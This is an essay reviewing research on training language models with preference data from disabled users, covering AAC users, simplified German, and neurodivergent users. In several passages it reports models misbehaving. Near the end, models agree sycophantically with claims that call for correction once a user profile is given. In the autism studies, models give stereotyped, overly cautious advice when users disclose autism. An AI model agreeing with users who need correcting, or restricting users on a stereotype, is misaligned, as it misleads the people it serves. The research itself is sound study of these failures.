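Swearing is another likely source of disagreement. Raters asked to penalize offensive text would probably mark down a suggestion with a curse in it, even if the user swears all the time. Weinberg and colleagues used a toxicity filter to remove 269 messages from the training data, partly because Weinberg didn't trust the model to swear at the right moment. He could still type those words fairly quickly. If a developer made the same choice for everyone, a person who uses a switch would have to spell out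 each curse.

A developer could instead train on which suggestions users accept, but that data would mix suggestions users want with ones they tolerate to avoid ten minutes of typing. Frisch and colleagues expect people to accept longer predictions more often as they tire. A reward model trained on those choices could learn a preference for long suggestions that only reflects users' exhaustion.

The log reviews that Frisch and colleagues propose would give better data because users could judge each sentence later, with nobody waiting for a reply. Rating one sentence at a time would also take less effort than comparing several. But the logs may be incomplete. Within two weeks of starting to record his messages, Weinberg noticed that he was avoiding swearing, gossip and dark jokes. He once went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour.

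None of these studies trained or tested a reward model on AAC users' judgements. Weinberg's comparison of models comes closest, but he used it to choose a model that had already had supervised fine-tuning, not to train one. The overly formal phrases in Valencia and colleagues' study could come from preference training, written text in pretraining, or the instructions given to the model. To find out, researchers could have AAC users first state what they mean, then check whether a reward model scores the suggestion these users would choose above the one typical raters prefer.

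The studies also don't cover AAC users who ask an ordinary chatbot a question in two or three words. A request like "rash new pills" could mean the person wants a list of side effects or help deciding whether to call a doctor. Asking which they mean would usually be sensible, but at 2 words a minute a five-word reply takes two and a half minutes. A yes-or-no question would be much less work to answer.

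## Preferences of people with intellectual disabilities

Researchers in Switzerland and Austria have trained language models on the judgements of people with intellectual disabilities, which none of the AAC studies did with AAC users. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Direct Preference Optimization*, Gao, Johnson and colleagues (2025) asked participants which of two simplified sentences they understood better, then tuned the models on their choices with DPO. Comparing each model before and after DPO let the researchers see what preference training itself changed, which most studies of disabled users can't do. The models barely learned to predict the participants' choices, and it is hard to tell whether the method, the task or a lack of strong preferences was responsible.

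### Collecting the comparisons

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to rewrite sentences of German news in simpler German. The 3,600 training examples came from the Austrian Press Agency, which publishes news at two levels of simplicity. Each model then wrote 20 versions of each of 8,000 sentences. Thirteen people with a background in computational linguistics searched these for pairs of accurate versions that gave the same amount of information but simplified the same sentence in different ways. The final dataset, HF4ATS, has 3,009 pairs that both groups of raters judged.

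The target-group raters were 15 people with mild to moderate intellectual disabilities, aged 27 on average. The researchers built them a simple tablet app that showed two sentences, each with a button meaning "I understand this text better". The chosen sentence turned green, and raters could go back to earlier pairs or submit their work at any time. The app left out the original news sentence to reduce the reading. A coordinator read the instructions aloud, demonstrated examples and stayed to help. Raters received 10 euros an hour.

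Four experts in text simplification judged the same pairs, and two of them could also see the original sentence. The question can't have meant quite the same thing to them. An expert presumably understands both sentences, so the experts were proxy raters, guessing what somebody else would understand.

### Would they make the same choice again?

Gao and colleagues showed each person some sentence pairs twice, aiming for 40 to 45 repeated pairs per person, with the two sentences in random order. They measured self-agreement with Cohen's kappa. With two options, making the same choice half the time gives a kappa of 0, 65% of the time gives 0.30, and 88% gives 0.76.

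They used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement between people. It has the same scale but can handle any number of raters. They calculated it separately for the sentences each model had written.

| | People with intellectual disabilities | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Self-agreement, lowest to highest person | −0.05 to 0.30 | 0.38 to 0.76 |
| Agreement within the group, lowest to highest model | −0.02 to 0.02 | 0.25 to 0.54 |
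| How often they chose the left-hand sentence | 36.65% | 47.44% |

Self-agreement scores are available for ten of the 15 target-group raters. They average about 0.07, which means these raters repeated their earlier choice about 53% of the time. With 40 to 45 repeats, someone choosing at random would usually score between −0.3 and 0.3, so even the most consistent target-group rater's score could be due to chance.

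### What the models learned

The researchers trained each of the three models twice, once on the target group's choices and once on the experts'. They then calculated a win rate for each of the six resulting models. The win rate is the share of unseen pairs in which DPO's implicit reward is higher for the sentence the rater picked. A model that had learned nothing would score about 50%.

A model with a high win rate can recognize preferred sentences but may not write them. To test its writing, a helper assembled 50 new pairs for each model, each with one sentence the model wrote before DPO and one it wrote after. The four most consistent target-group raters judged the models trained on their group's choices, and the four experts judged the models trained on expert choices. Neither group knew which sentence came from before DPO and which from after.

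| Starting model | Win rate, target group | Win rate, experts | Target group chose the sentence from after DPO | Experts chose the sentence from after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoLeo-Llama | 52% | 61% | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 | 51% | 61% | 40% | 50% |
| LeoLM-Mistral | 44% | 61% | 47% | 55% |

The last two columns average four people's choices. The test set for win rates had 602 judgements across both groups. On half that number, random guessing would usually score between 44% and 56%, so the target-group models did about as well as chance and the expert models did clearly better.

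To test the new pairs for statistical significance, the researchers took the majority verdict on each pair and broke ties at random. A model had to win at least 32 of its 50 pairs to pass. None of the target-group models did. One expert model passed, and a second passed when the researchers left out the only one of the four experts who usually preferred the older sentences. The test is demanding for so few pairs, since a model that truly won 60% of verdicts would pass only about a third of the time.

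In this test, the target-group raters chose the sentence from after DPO in 262 of 600 judgements in total, or 44%. If they had chosen at random, a result that low would occur only about once in a thousand tries. Training on their group's choices seems to have made the sentences slightly worse for them.

It isn't clear what they disliked. Two of the three models' sentences had become much less similar in meaning to professional simplifications, as measured by BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity. But the Llama 3.1 model's score had hardly changed, and its new sentences were the least popular.

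### Why the choices look random

People with intellectual disabilities differ a lot in how they read, so they could easily want different things from a simplified sentence. That would explain why they disagreed with one another, but not why individuals changed their answers when given the same choice again, since someone with unusual but firm preferences would answer consistently.

Gao and colleagues report that raters sometimes struggled because the two sentences in a pair were very similar or equally suitable. Both sentences came from a model already tuned to write simply. The experts were fairly consistent on the same pairs, so the sentences did differ noticeably. But an expert may notice a broken rule of simplified German that doesn't affect whether a reader understands the sentence.

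Comparing sentences was a burdensome task for the target-group raters. In the final test, they took about a minute per pair, while the experts took about 20 seconds. The task also requires memory, because the reader has to keep the first sentence in mind while reading the second. The sentences were shown without the rest of the article, and a sentence like "But there are big differences", which appears in the source data, is easy to read but impossible to understand alone. According to *A person-centered approach to home and community-based services outcome measurement*, research suggests that people are more likely to give biased responses to more demanding questions.

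The target-group raters chose the left-hand sentence in only 36.65% of 3,009 pairs, although the order was random. This is too far below 50% to be chance. According to the same source, people with intellectual disabilities may be prone to recency bias, a tendency to pick the last option they encountered. Perhaps the right-hand button was also easier to reach.

But position can't account for most of the inconsistency unless raters' opposite habits cancelled out in the average. Suppose raters sometimes ignored the text and picked the right-hand sentence, and otherwise chose by content. They would have had to ignore the text about 27% of the time to produce the 36.65%. If their other choices had been perfectly consistent, their self-agreement would still have been about 0.54, far above the actual 0.07. The calculation would change if some raters always picked the right-hand sentence and others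 always picked the left, but the researchers give only the group's average, which can't show whether this happened.

The target group may have supplied too little data. Each group provided about 2,400 pairs for training, which was enough for the experts' models to learn something, so the number of pairs wasn't the only problem. But noisy choices carry less information. Under simple assumptions, the number of comparisons needed is inversely proportional to the kappa score, so matching the experts' data would take about eight times as many comparisons from the target group. At a pair a minute, that means more than 300 hours of reading instead of 40.

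DPO can teach a model to simplify text when the training signal is clear. *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used it to simplify Russian for learners at three levels of ability. The best model hit the intended level 87% of the time, according to an automatic measure of complexity, but the paper reports that the texts for beginners still need to preserve meaning better.

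Similar pairs and a tiring task together seem the most likely explanation. The 44% in the final test suggests that the choices weren't pure noise. So do the results of training only on the four most consistent people, which gave win rates of 51%, 58% and 61% on those people's choices. Two of the three models had apparently learned something, although the test set was small.

### Did the experts' preferences fail to transfer?

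Gao and colleagues examined whether models trained on the choices of experts, who are much easier to recruit, also suit people with intellectual disabilities. They tested the models on the choices of the four most consistent raters from this target group. Win rates were around 50%, which they interpret as a sign of limited generalization from experts to the target group.

The inconsistent choices make this hard to conclude. Suppose a person has a stable preference about each pair but clicks on the sentence they prefer only with probability a. When they see the pair again, they make the same choice with probability a² + (1 − a)², and their kappa is (2a − 1)². For the four most consistent people, whose kappas range from 0.07 to 0.30, this gives values of a from 63% to 77%, with an average of about 70%. Even a model that predicted each person's preferences perfectly would match only about 70%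 of their clicks on average.

The expert-trained models had a win rate of only 61% even at predicting experts. Because the experts' clicks were noisy too, the same reasoning implies that the models identified the experts' underlying preference about 65% of the time. If the four target-group raters had exactly the same preferences as the experts, the models would be expected to match about 56% of the target group's clicks.

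The win rates that Gao and colleagues report for these four people are consistent with a test set of 128 pairs. On a set that size, random choices would usually score between 41% and 59%. The experiment could therefore have produced a result near 50% even if the two groups had the same preferences, so it doesn't show that their preferences differ or that expert preferences transfer.

There is some evidence that the groups do differ. The researchers used a German readability formula that combines the share of long words with average sentence length to score text from 4 (very simple) to 15 (very complex). Training on the experts' choices lowered the average score from 6.2 to 4.5, while training on the target group's choices lowered it only to 5.9. The experts evidently preferred short words and sentences, and the models could learn that preference. The target-group raters may have cared less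 about length, or noise in their choices may have hidden the same preference.

### Is a recorded choice a preference?

A click does not prove that a rater has a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, that developers should find out whether raters' answers are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They cite a 1964 study in which people who were asked the same political questions at different times often gave unrelated answers.

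Raters may give inconsistent answers when they have no opinion and respond only because the task requires it, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. In PRISM, one rater scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a standard greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Raters may also have a constructed preference, which they put together on the spot from whatever comes to mind. One rater gave scores of 87 and 54 to a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive. A confusing task or a misread text can also cause measurement artifacts that make answers inconsistent.

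Ghafouri and colleagues expect a genuine preference to stay fairly stable over time, hold when the wording changes, fit with the person's related views and predict what they do. They classified 44 cases in which a PRISM rater had changed their score for an identical exchange by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences and four to artifacts, and considered one a genuine but unsettled preference. Since they classified only inconsistent cases, these figures don't show how common each type is among all ratings.

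HF4ATS tested only whether choices were stable over time. A low kappa could come from a person who found both sentences equally clear or from one who was too tired to read them. Either sentence will do for the first person, which is useful for the developer to know, but DPO would still train the model to favour whichever one they happened to click.

The experts' high self-agreement also doesn't prove they were measuring the right thing. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that two groups can interpret a question differently and each answer it consistently, and that repeating the question won't reveal this. If the experts were judging which sentence better followed the rules of simplified German, they could be very consistent about something that doesn't help the reader.

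### Who would a consistency filter remove?

Ghafouri and colleagues examined the effect of an obvious remedy, discarding raters who contradict themselves, in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases.

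Filtering therefore removes random error but also changes whose opinion prevails. The new verdicts aren't necessarily better. Someone who gives every prompt 100 is never inconsistent, so a filter like this may favour people with extreme views over people who think about each case. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves reward models.

In HF4ATS, a kappa cutoff of 0.35 would have kept all four experts and removed every target-group rater with a score. The dataset would have looked much cleaner but contained no judgements from the people it was for.

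Ghafouri and colleagues found that the demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits they measured explained almost none of raters' inconsistency, and concluded that the problem isn't confined to particular groups. Intellectual disability is probably different from those traits. *Can you tell people's cognitive ability level from their response patterns* (Schneider, Hernandez and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which people with lower cognitive ability gave more conflicting or random answers to questionnaires. These links were modest, so a filter for inconsistent answers wouldn't remove everyone with low test scores, but it would remove a larger share of them than of other people.

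Filtering within the target group is easier to defend, and it may have helped two of the three models. But the people who answer most consistently could well be the best readers in the group. A model tuned to their choices might suit them but still be too hard for the others, who need simplification more. Even the full group included nobody with a severe intellectual disability.

A developer could instead treat inconsistent answers as a fault in the task. *Questioning the answer* describes a similar dispute about acquiescence, the tendency to say yes to any question. Since the 1980s, many psychologists have considered acquiescence a characteristic of people with intellectual disabilities. Researchers who studied the conversations closely, such as Mark Rapley, argued that it depends just as much on how the interviewer asks. If the same is true when raters compare sentences, a developer should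 try sentences that differ more, shorter sessions and a "no difference" option before concluding that the raters have no preferences.

### Choosing a text and understanding it

HF4ATS recorded which sentence people said they understood better, but nobody tested their understanding. *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities* (Säuberli, Deilen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by a partly overlapping team, shows why this matters. In the study, 18 people with intellectual disabilities and 18 people without them read German texts on a tablet. Each of the twelve texts had three versions: the original, a simplification by trained experts and a simplification by a language model. Everyone read only one version of each text.

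After reading a text, participants rated its difficulty on a five-point scale with words, colours and faces. They then answered four multiple-choice questions with the text still in front of them. The app also recorded their reading speed and how long they took to answer.

The participants with intellectual disabilities answered 47.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 92.8% for the other participants. Guessing would give about 25%. The researchers used a statistical model to separate the difficulty of each version from the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the readers.

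| Measure | What it showed for readers with intellectual disabilities |
|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | Originals hardest, expert simplifications easiest, with small differences |
| Difficulty ratings | Automatic simplifications rated slightly easier than originals; no clear difference between expert simplifications and originals |
| Time taken to answer | Slightly shorter for expert simplifications; no difference between automatic ones and originals |
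| Reading speed | Originals read or skipped fastest |

Trained experts wrote the manual simplifications, following guidelines tested with target readers, so a good measure should show that those versions were easier. The questions did this best. The ratings did it worst, favouring the automatic versions, which had only a modest effect on comprehension. If a developer had trained a model on those ratings, it would have learned to write texts that seem easy.

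Säuberli and colleagues suggest that the automatic texts may have looked like the simplified texts these readers already knew. That familiarity has some value, because it seems to have encouraged people to keep reading. Some participants went through texts at thousands of words a minute, which means they were skipping them, and they did this more with the originals. Participants with intellectual disabilities averaged 203 words a minute, compared with 168 for those without disabilities. Treating fast reading as a sign of an easy text would therefore have led to the opposite conclusion.

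Skipping also helps explain the ratings. In *Towards Holistic Human Evaluation of Automatic Text Simplification*, Carrer, Säuberli and colleagues (2024) point out that some people probably rated texts they hadn't read carefully. A rating of an unread text is a clear example of a non-attitude. When people answer questions about a text they haven't read, they are right only as often as if they had guessed, so their lack of understanding lowers their scores.

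The readers without disabilities would have been poor substitutes for those with intellectual disabilities. They found the automatic simplifications at least as hard as the originals, perhaps because they were more sensitive to grammatical mistakes. Four experts in simplified German also gave the automatic texts their lowest marks for simplicity, 3.4 out of 5 compared with 4.3 for the expert versions. These proxy raters were right that the automatic texts were worse than the expert versions, but their low opinion doesn't show that the texts were useless to their intended readers.

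With 18 readers in each group, most of the differences in the study are uncertain, and the simplification model was much weaker than current ones. The researchers also removed nine of the 48 questions from the results for the automatically simplified texts because the model had deleted the relevant information. That was fair for a test of clarity, but it means that omissions don't lower the scores.

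### Other signs that liking and usefulness differ

Deaf readers may face a similar conflict. In *Design and Evaluation of an Automatic Text Simplification Prototype*, Alonzo, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked Deaf and hard-of-hearing people how they would like a simplification tool to work, then built one from the popular choices. Participants said they valued reading fluently and efficiently. They found the tool useful and tended to like pop-ups that replaced a difficult word with an easier one. But the researchers observed that the tool could affect participants' reading speed and make them feel they had to reread. Training on what these readers liked might therefore slow their reading, although this conflict is only potential and some people may think a slower read is worth it.

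A readability formula also cannot settle which text is better. For *Beyond Readability Metrics*, Kumar, Glazko and colleagues interviewed 11 people at three US disability organizations who write or oversee plain-language documents for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities. They also analysed the original and simplified versions of 33 documents. The simplified versions averaged 10.2 on a formula that estimates the US school grade needed to read a text. Published guidelines recommend levels ranging from third to eighth grade, yet the interviewees said the documents met their communities' needs.

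Practitioners cared about accuracy, completeness and explanations of hard terms, all of which can make a text longer. A voting guide that explains what a ballot measure is may score worse on a readability formula than one that leaves the term out. The expert-trained models' score of 4.5 on such a formula in HF4ATS therefore may not mean that they were better. However, Kumar and colleagues studied the writers and not the readers, so the documents may have been too hard for some of their intended readers. The practitioners who used AI treated its output as a draft for a person to check in full.

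### Rating one sentence at a time

Gao and colleagues propose replacing comparisons with an easier task. Raters would label one sentence at a time as desirable or undesirable, and developers would train on these labels with a method called KTO. Raters would read half as much for each judgement and would not have to choose between left and right.

*KTO* (2024) builds on the same implicit reward as DPO. Call this reward r, and let z be a baseline, roughly the average reward of the model's answers. Leaving aside a weight that developers can set for each kind of label, training reduces

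1 − σ(r − z) for a desirable answer, and 1 − σ(z − r) for an undesirable one.

Training therefore moves desirable answers above the baseline and undesirable ones below it. The function σ is steepest in the middle and almost flat at the ends, so a label has the most effect when the answer is near the baseline. If someone labels a sentence desirable but the model scores it very low, the model hardly changes. This makes KTO tolerant of mistaken clicks, which is attractive for data like HF4ATS.

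The same feature could hurt a minority. A label that contradicts everything else in the data may be a mistake, or it may come from the one rater with an unusual need. KTO would largely ignore it in either case. *KTO* presents it as an advantage that, when raters contradict one another, KTO is less likely than DPO to produce the answer the minority preferred.

People with intellectual disabilities may also find it hard to say no. *A person-centered approach to home and community-based services outcome measurement* lists a tendency to choose positive or agreeable options among the biases found in this group. In *A Human-in/on-the-Loop Framework for Accessible Text Generation*, Moreno and Martínez (2026) describe an experiment in which 25 people with intellectual disabilities and 25 older adults judged whether proposed synonyms suited a difficult word. The people with intellectual disabilities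 rejected every synonym in 7.6% of cases, and the older adults did so in 16.6%. Those with intellectual disabilities may have been more flexible about words, as Moreno and Martínez suggest, or more reluctant to reject what they were offered. If raters call nearly everything desirable, KTO has few undesirable examples to learn from.

Gao and colleagues also suggest splitting the existing HF4ATS pairs, so that each chosen sentence counts as desirable and each rejected one as undesirable. That would be easy to try, but the labels would come from the same clicks, including those that depended on position. If a rater thought both sentences were fine, one would still be labeled undesirable. Getting the benefits of an easier task would require new ratings.

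Even new ratings might not be reliable. Säuberli and colleagues collected difficulty ratings for one text at a time, and these were the least successful measure for readers with intellectual disabilities. Answering yes or no about one sentence is much easier than rating a text of up to 600 words on a five-point scale, so KTO could still work better than those results suggest. Nobody has tested KTO with these raters.

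## Whether telling the model about a disability is enough

Usable judgements from disabled raters are hard to get, and a developer might argue that they are also unnecessary. A blind person doesn't need default answers that suit blind people if the model adapts as soon as they say they are blind.

The reply that users can tell the model about their disability is strong because disclosure removes the reason minorities get outvoted. Once a user mentions a screen reader, the model no longer has to give blind and sighted people the same answer, and it may have learned what to change from pretraining alone. The assistant can also save the information and apply it to every later conversation. But disclosure is enough only if the model makes the right changes and the user is able and willing to ask for them.

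### Labels, needs and instructions

What the user says determines how much the model has to guess.

| What a dyslexic user might write | What the model still has to infer |
|---|---|
| "I'm dyslexic." | What this person finds hard, and what to do about it |
| "I lose my place in long paragraphs." | What to do about it |
| "Put the answer first and keep paragraphs under three lines." | Very little |

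An instruction gives the model the least room to stereotype, but the user has to know what would help. Instructions can also cover the model's conduct, as in "Don't suggest ways to seem less autistic."

### What NDBench found

In *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, Gupta and Buryi (2026) built a test called NDBench to see what models do with this kind of information. They put 24 questions to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some questions were about planning a task or understanding a technical idea, some described a distressing experience, and some asked how to act more "normal".

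The models gave 576 answers under three conditions: with no system prompt, with a profile of a neurodivergent user, and with the profile plus four instructions. The four invented profiles covered autism, ADHD, dyslexia, and autism combined with ADHD. The instructions told the model to use headings and lists, break tasks into small steps, briefly acknowledge the user's experience before giving advice, and never recommend masking neurodivergent traits. Two language models then scored each answer from 0 to 4 for how much it encouraged masking.

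| Average change compared with no profile | Profile only | Profile and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | +38.8 | +83.8 |
| Headings | +1.57 | +2.24 |
| Words in each numbered step | +6.0 | +12.6 |
| Masking score, GPT-5 | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Masking score, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.02 | −0.25 |

The profile alone produced most of the extra headings and nearly half of the extra length, but it barely affected advice to mask. Adding the instructions cut GPT-5's masking score from 0.78 to 0.50 and Claude's from 0.56 to 0.31.

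In one question, a user whose boss keeps telling them to "read the room" asks how to force themselves to act more normal. Without a profile, both models gave practical tips for behaving like everyone else in meetings. With the instructions, both rejected the goal of acting normal, and one offered a "translation system" for turning vague social cues into something concrete.

The fall in masking scores is mainly evidence that models follow instructions, since the instructions banned the behaviour that the judges scored. The result for the profile alone is more informative, because it shows that the models didn't infer the ban from it. It isn't obvious that they should have, since the profile listed traits and preferences about format, detail and tone, and a person with those preferences may still want to know how to get through a meeting without annoying their boss.

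The profile also combined a label with a description of needs, so NDBench can't show which of the two changed the structure of the answers. The statistical evidence is probably weaker than it looks. The condition without a profile was the same for all four invented users, so its 192 answers came from only 48 pairings of a model and a question, and Gupta and Buryi set the models to vary their answers as little as possible.

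No neurodivergent person rated the answers, so nobody knows whether the changes helped. The fully instructed answers were 22% longer, which could be a problem for someone with ADHD who loses track halfway through. They also contained far fewer words like "maybe" and "might", which makes advice easier to follow but can make uncertain advice sound certain.

Some of the reported figures are inconsistent, though the differences don't change the direction of the results. The two judges' agreement on masking is 0.835 in the text and 0.808 in a table, and their agreement on how well answers acknowledged the user's experience is 0.735 and 0.700. A later passage gives the instructed masking scores as 0.40 and 0.29 instead of 0.50 and 0.31, which would make both reductions nearly half.

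Gupta and Buryi also take the low scores for infantilizing and stereotyping as a sign that models seldom patronize neurodivergent users. This is hard to accept, because the judges agreed no better than chance on either measure (agreement was −0.70 on infantilizing and −0.03 on stereotyping).

### When a label brings a stereotype with it

Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, tested whether stating a disability, without further detail, changes a model's advice. They asked six models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, to choose between two options in everyday dilemmas, such as whether to join colleagues for drinks after a draining day. Across 345,000 answers, they compared the models' choices when the prompt included a sentence like "I am autistic" with their choices when it didn't.

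Mentioning autism made the models about 2.4 times as likely, on average, to advise declining a social invitation. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate rose from 15.5% to 74.4%. Most of the models also became more likely to advise avoiding a confrontation, choosing something familiar over something new, and staying home instead of going on a date.

Contrasting descriptions of a specific trait, such as "I have poor social skills" and "I have good social skills", also led to significantly different advice in 64 of 72 combinations of model and trait. Mentioning autism changed the advice significantly in 36. This supports the idea that models adapt when told something specific, although the researchers had designed each dilemma to be sensitive to its trait.

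Across dilemmas, the label's effect correlated only weakly with the effects of those traits, averaging between 0.01 and 0.33 depending on the model. The label therefore seems to do more than make models assume the traits. Wohn and colleagues suggest that it also triggers general caution and a tendency to say what an autistic person would supposedly like to hear.

These models are now old, and a real assistant could discuss both options instead of having to pick one. The study also can't show whether the caution came from preference training, since it tested only finished models.

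The researchers then interviewed 11 autistic adults, who disagreed about examples of the advice. One was furious that a model had discouraged a user from asking somebody out, while another thought the same advice made sense. A third appreciated caution because it might prevent burnout. A fourth said, "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." Some viewed the advice more favourably after reading a model's explanation, which might mention the user's comfort, even though the recommendation hadn't changed.

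Only one of the 11 said they wouldn't mention autism when asking for this kind of advice. Several thought it better to describe the relevant traits than to give only the label. One suggested asking each question with and without the disclosure and comparing the answers, which doubles the amount to read.

A label can also affect how a model portrays autistic people to others. Park, Beltran and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*, had GPT-4o mini play four students working on a group assignment. They ran the simulation 120 times, making a different student autistic in each quarter of the runs and changing almost nothing else. When questioned after a conversation, the non-autistic characters reported difficulties 58% of the time if the other student was autistic and 43% of the time if not. In 77% of cases,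 they said they had treated the autistic student differently because of autism. The autistic characters mostly didn't report being treated differently, and they rated their treatment 9.2 out of 10.

Park and colleagues conclude that the model portrays autistic people as socially dependent. The questions may have encouraged this portrayal, because several were directly about the effects of autism. Playing a character is also a different task from advising a user, so the simulation is weaker evidence than the changes in advice.

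People who aren't autistic may not notice when a portrayal of autism is wrong. In *NeuroBridge* by Haroon, Toumanios and colleagues (2025), 12 neurotypical people chatted with an AI character that took language literally, and most considered it an accurate portrayal. They may have been right, since autistic advisers had helped design the character, but they had no good way to check. If a developer asked similar raters whether a model had adapted well to an autistic user, the raters could easily reward a stereotype they recognized.

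### The workarounds people already use

Many neurodivergent people have already tried telling the model what they need. *Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens* (Carik, Ping and colleagues, 2024) coded 1,653 Reddit posts and comments about AI from discussions among people with autism, ADHD, dyslexia and social anxiety. The posts date from November 2022 to January 2024, so they describe much weaker models than today's. The paper paraphrases them to protect people's privacy.

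One person with ADHD found ChatGPT's answers "very neurotypical" and went through many rounds of rewording to get something that matched how they think. Another shared a prompt that makes ChatGPT act as an ADHD coach, asking for the day's tasks and putting the easiest first to build momentum. An autistic user's mind goes blank when anyone questions them, so they rewrote a popular prompt in which ChatGPT acts as a life coach and asks detailed questions, and posted the new version.

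A model could hardly have inferred that need from the word "autistic". Wohn and colleagues suggest training models to ask follow-up questions when a disclosure is vague, but those questions would be a barrier for this user.

Asking the model to change its wording cannot solve every problem. A dyslexic user pointed out that they still had to read whatever ChatGPT wrote, however helpful it was. Other users wanted to speak and listen instead, which requires a change to the app.

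Many autistic users want help with masking, which NDBench counted as harmful. Several in the Reddit study used ChatGPT to make their emails sound right to neurotypical colleagues. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, analysed 3,984 social media posts by autistic people and also found that users valued this sort of translation. The risks these researchers list include the loss of an authentic identity through automated masking and the reinforcement of delusional thinking. Carik and colleagues cite research linking frequent masking to depression, anxiety and burnout.

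Letting users tell the model whether they want advice on masking is better than having the developer ban it or allow it by default, as long as users are free to change the instruction. A ban on all such advice would deny useful help to people who have decided that masking is worth it for one polite email, and allowing it by default might encourage people to hide who they are.

### When autistic workers preferred the model

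Ordinary chatbot advice can suit autistic people well. In *It's the only thing I can trust* (Jang, Moharana and colleagues, 2024), 11 autistic participants asked about their own social difficulties at work, putting their questions to both a chatbot based on GPT-4 and a human adviser disguised as a chatbot. Participants generally preferred the real chatbot, which they found convenient, well organized and earnest in tone. According to an account of the study from the Global Neurology Academy, the human adviser often asked what the user wanted to do and why, and most participants didn't want this.

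This finding counts against the assumption that a model must serve autistic people badly if few of its raters are autistic. But the study had 11 participants and used one GPT-4 chatbot, so it can't show how common the preference is or whether preference training produced it.

It also doesn't show that the advice was good. A specialist who helps autistic people find jobs reviewed the answers and considered some of them unhelpful. For example, the chatbot told someone who wanted to make friends to walk up to people and start talking, which many autistic people would find uncomfortable. But the specialist was judging on behalf of autistic users, and some of the people Wohn and colleagues interviewed objected to overly cautious advice. A single default for autistic users would not satisfy both those who want encouragement to socialize and those who want permission to stay home.

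### Who has to do the telling

If the model adapts only on request, disabled users have to do work that others don't. Typing the request is the smaller part of that work. Even for the slowest AAC users, spending several minutes on an instruction is reasonable if the assistant saves it and they only have to enter it once.

Knowing what to ask for is harder. Someone who lost their sight last month may not realize that an answer is confusing because it uses a table. A person with an intellectual disability may be unable to write an instruction about sentence length, or to notice that a simplified answer has left out a warning. The people who most need an adapted answer may therefore be the least able to ask for one.

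Telling the model about a disability isn't always enough. In Kodandaram and colleagues' study, ChatGPT told a user to click the green button after the user had said they were blind.

Disclosure also means giving up some privacy. Wohn and colleagues cite earlier research in which autistic people worried that a chatbot would treat them with stigma, or that a leak would reveal their autism to others. One of their own participants preferred to mention autism only in temporary chats, so that it wouldn't shape later answers. *Navigating Neurodivergence with AI Chatbots*, A11y Paradise's summary of research on neurodivergent users, reports that participants knew about the privacy risks but disregarded them when in distress.

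Telling the model how to answer usually reveals less about a user than telling it a diagnosis. Anyone might ask for short paragraphs with the answer first, including someone reading on a phone. But a request to describe buttons by touch strongly suggests that the user is blind.

Much of the objection about effort goes away if users can save their settings, and participants in Wohn and colleagues' interviews asked for this. One wanted a menu where they could enter information about themselves, instead of leaving the AI to learn it from their conversations. Carik and colleagues recommend that developers build in ready-made prompts for neurodivergent users. A developer could offer an option such as "I listen to answers" and write the detailed instructions behind it, so users wouldn't need to know why tables cause trouble.

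But a saved setting can be wrong for the next task, as when a user turns off bullet points for a cover letter and then needs instructions. Wohn and colleagues argue that disclosure should be specific and easy, but acknowledge that these aims conflict. More detail leaves the model less to guess, but takes the user longer to supply and keep up to date.

Better defaults would help people who can't or won't adjust settings, but no default can suit everyone. The case for settings is strongest where users' needs conflict. When a fault helps nobody, such as a direction to a menu that doesn't exist, the developer should fix it for everyone rather than rely on settings.

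### When adapting turns into agreeing

A model that adapts to a person may also become too ready to agree with them, a fault called sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this on 14 models. They wrote 3,298 messages, each containing a claim the model shouldn't simply accept, and aimed each at one of 953 invented people. They compared a model's answer to the message alone with its answer when a one-paragraph profile of that person came first.

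The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement (agreeing with a claim that called for correction or a caveat) in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so extra text about a person isn't enough to cause the effect. It seems to depend on the profile fitting the claim. The effect was smaller when a long conversation came between the profile and the message.

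Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't study disability, but their result is more worrying for saved labels and life stories than for formatting instructions, such as a request for short paragraphs. Suppose a user's settings say that they have managed their epilepsy for years and dislike being lectured, and they ask whether they can skip a dose before a party. The model should respect their experience and not lecture them, but it should still tell them that skipping a dose can cause a seizure.

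The study also examined preference training as a possible source of sycophancy. In three public datasets of human comparisons, raters chose the more agreeable answer slightly more often. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate. For false claims about morals or relationships, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while raters in Community Alignment, a dataset built to capture diverse values across five countries, slightly favoured the less agreeable one. This suggests that the choice of raters matters, although the two datasets also contain different questions and answers.

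In another experiment, the researchers changed the training itself. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage agreement, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had a language model write scoring rules favouring each value and others favouring its opposite. They trained copies of a small Llama model with reinforcement learning, using another model to score answers by those rules. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% after training in favour of the values and 36.9% after training against them. Agreement was higher after training in favour for all 20 values, but for values picked at random the difference went in both directions.

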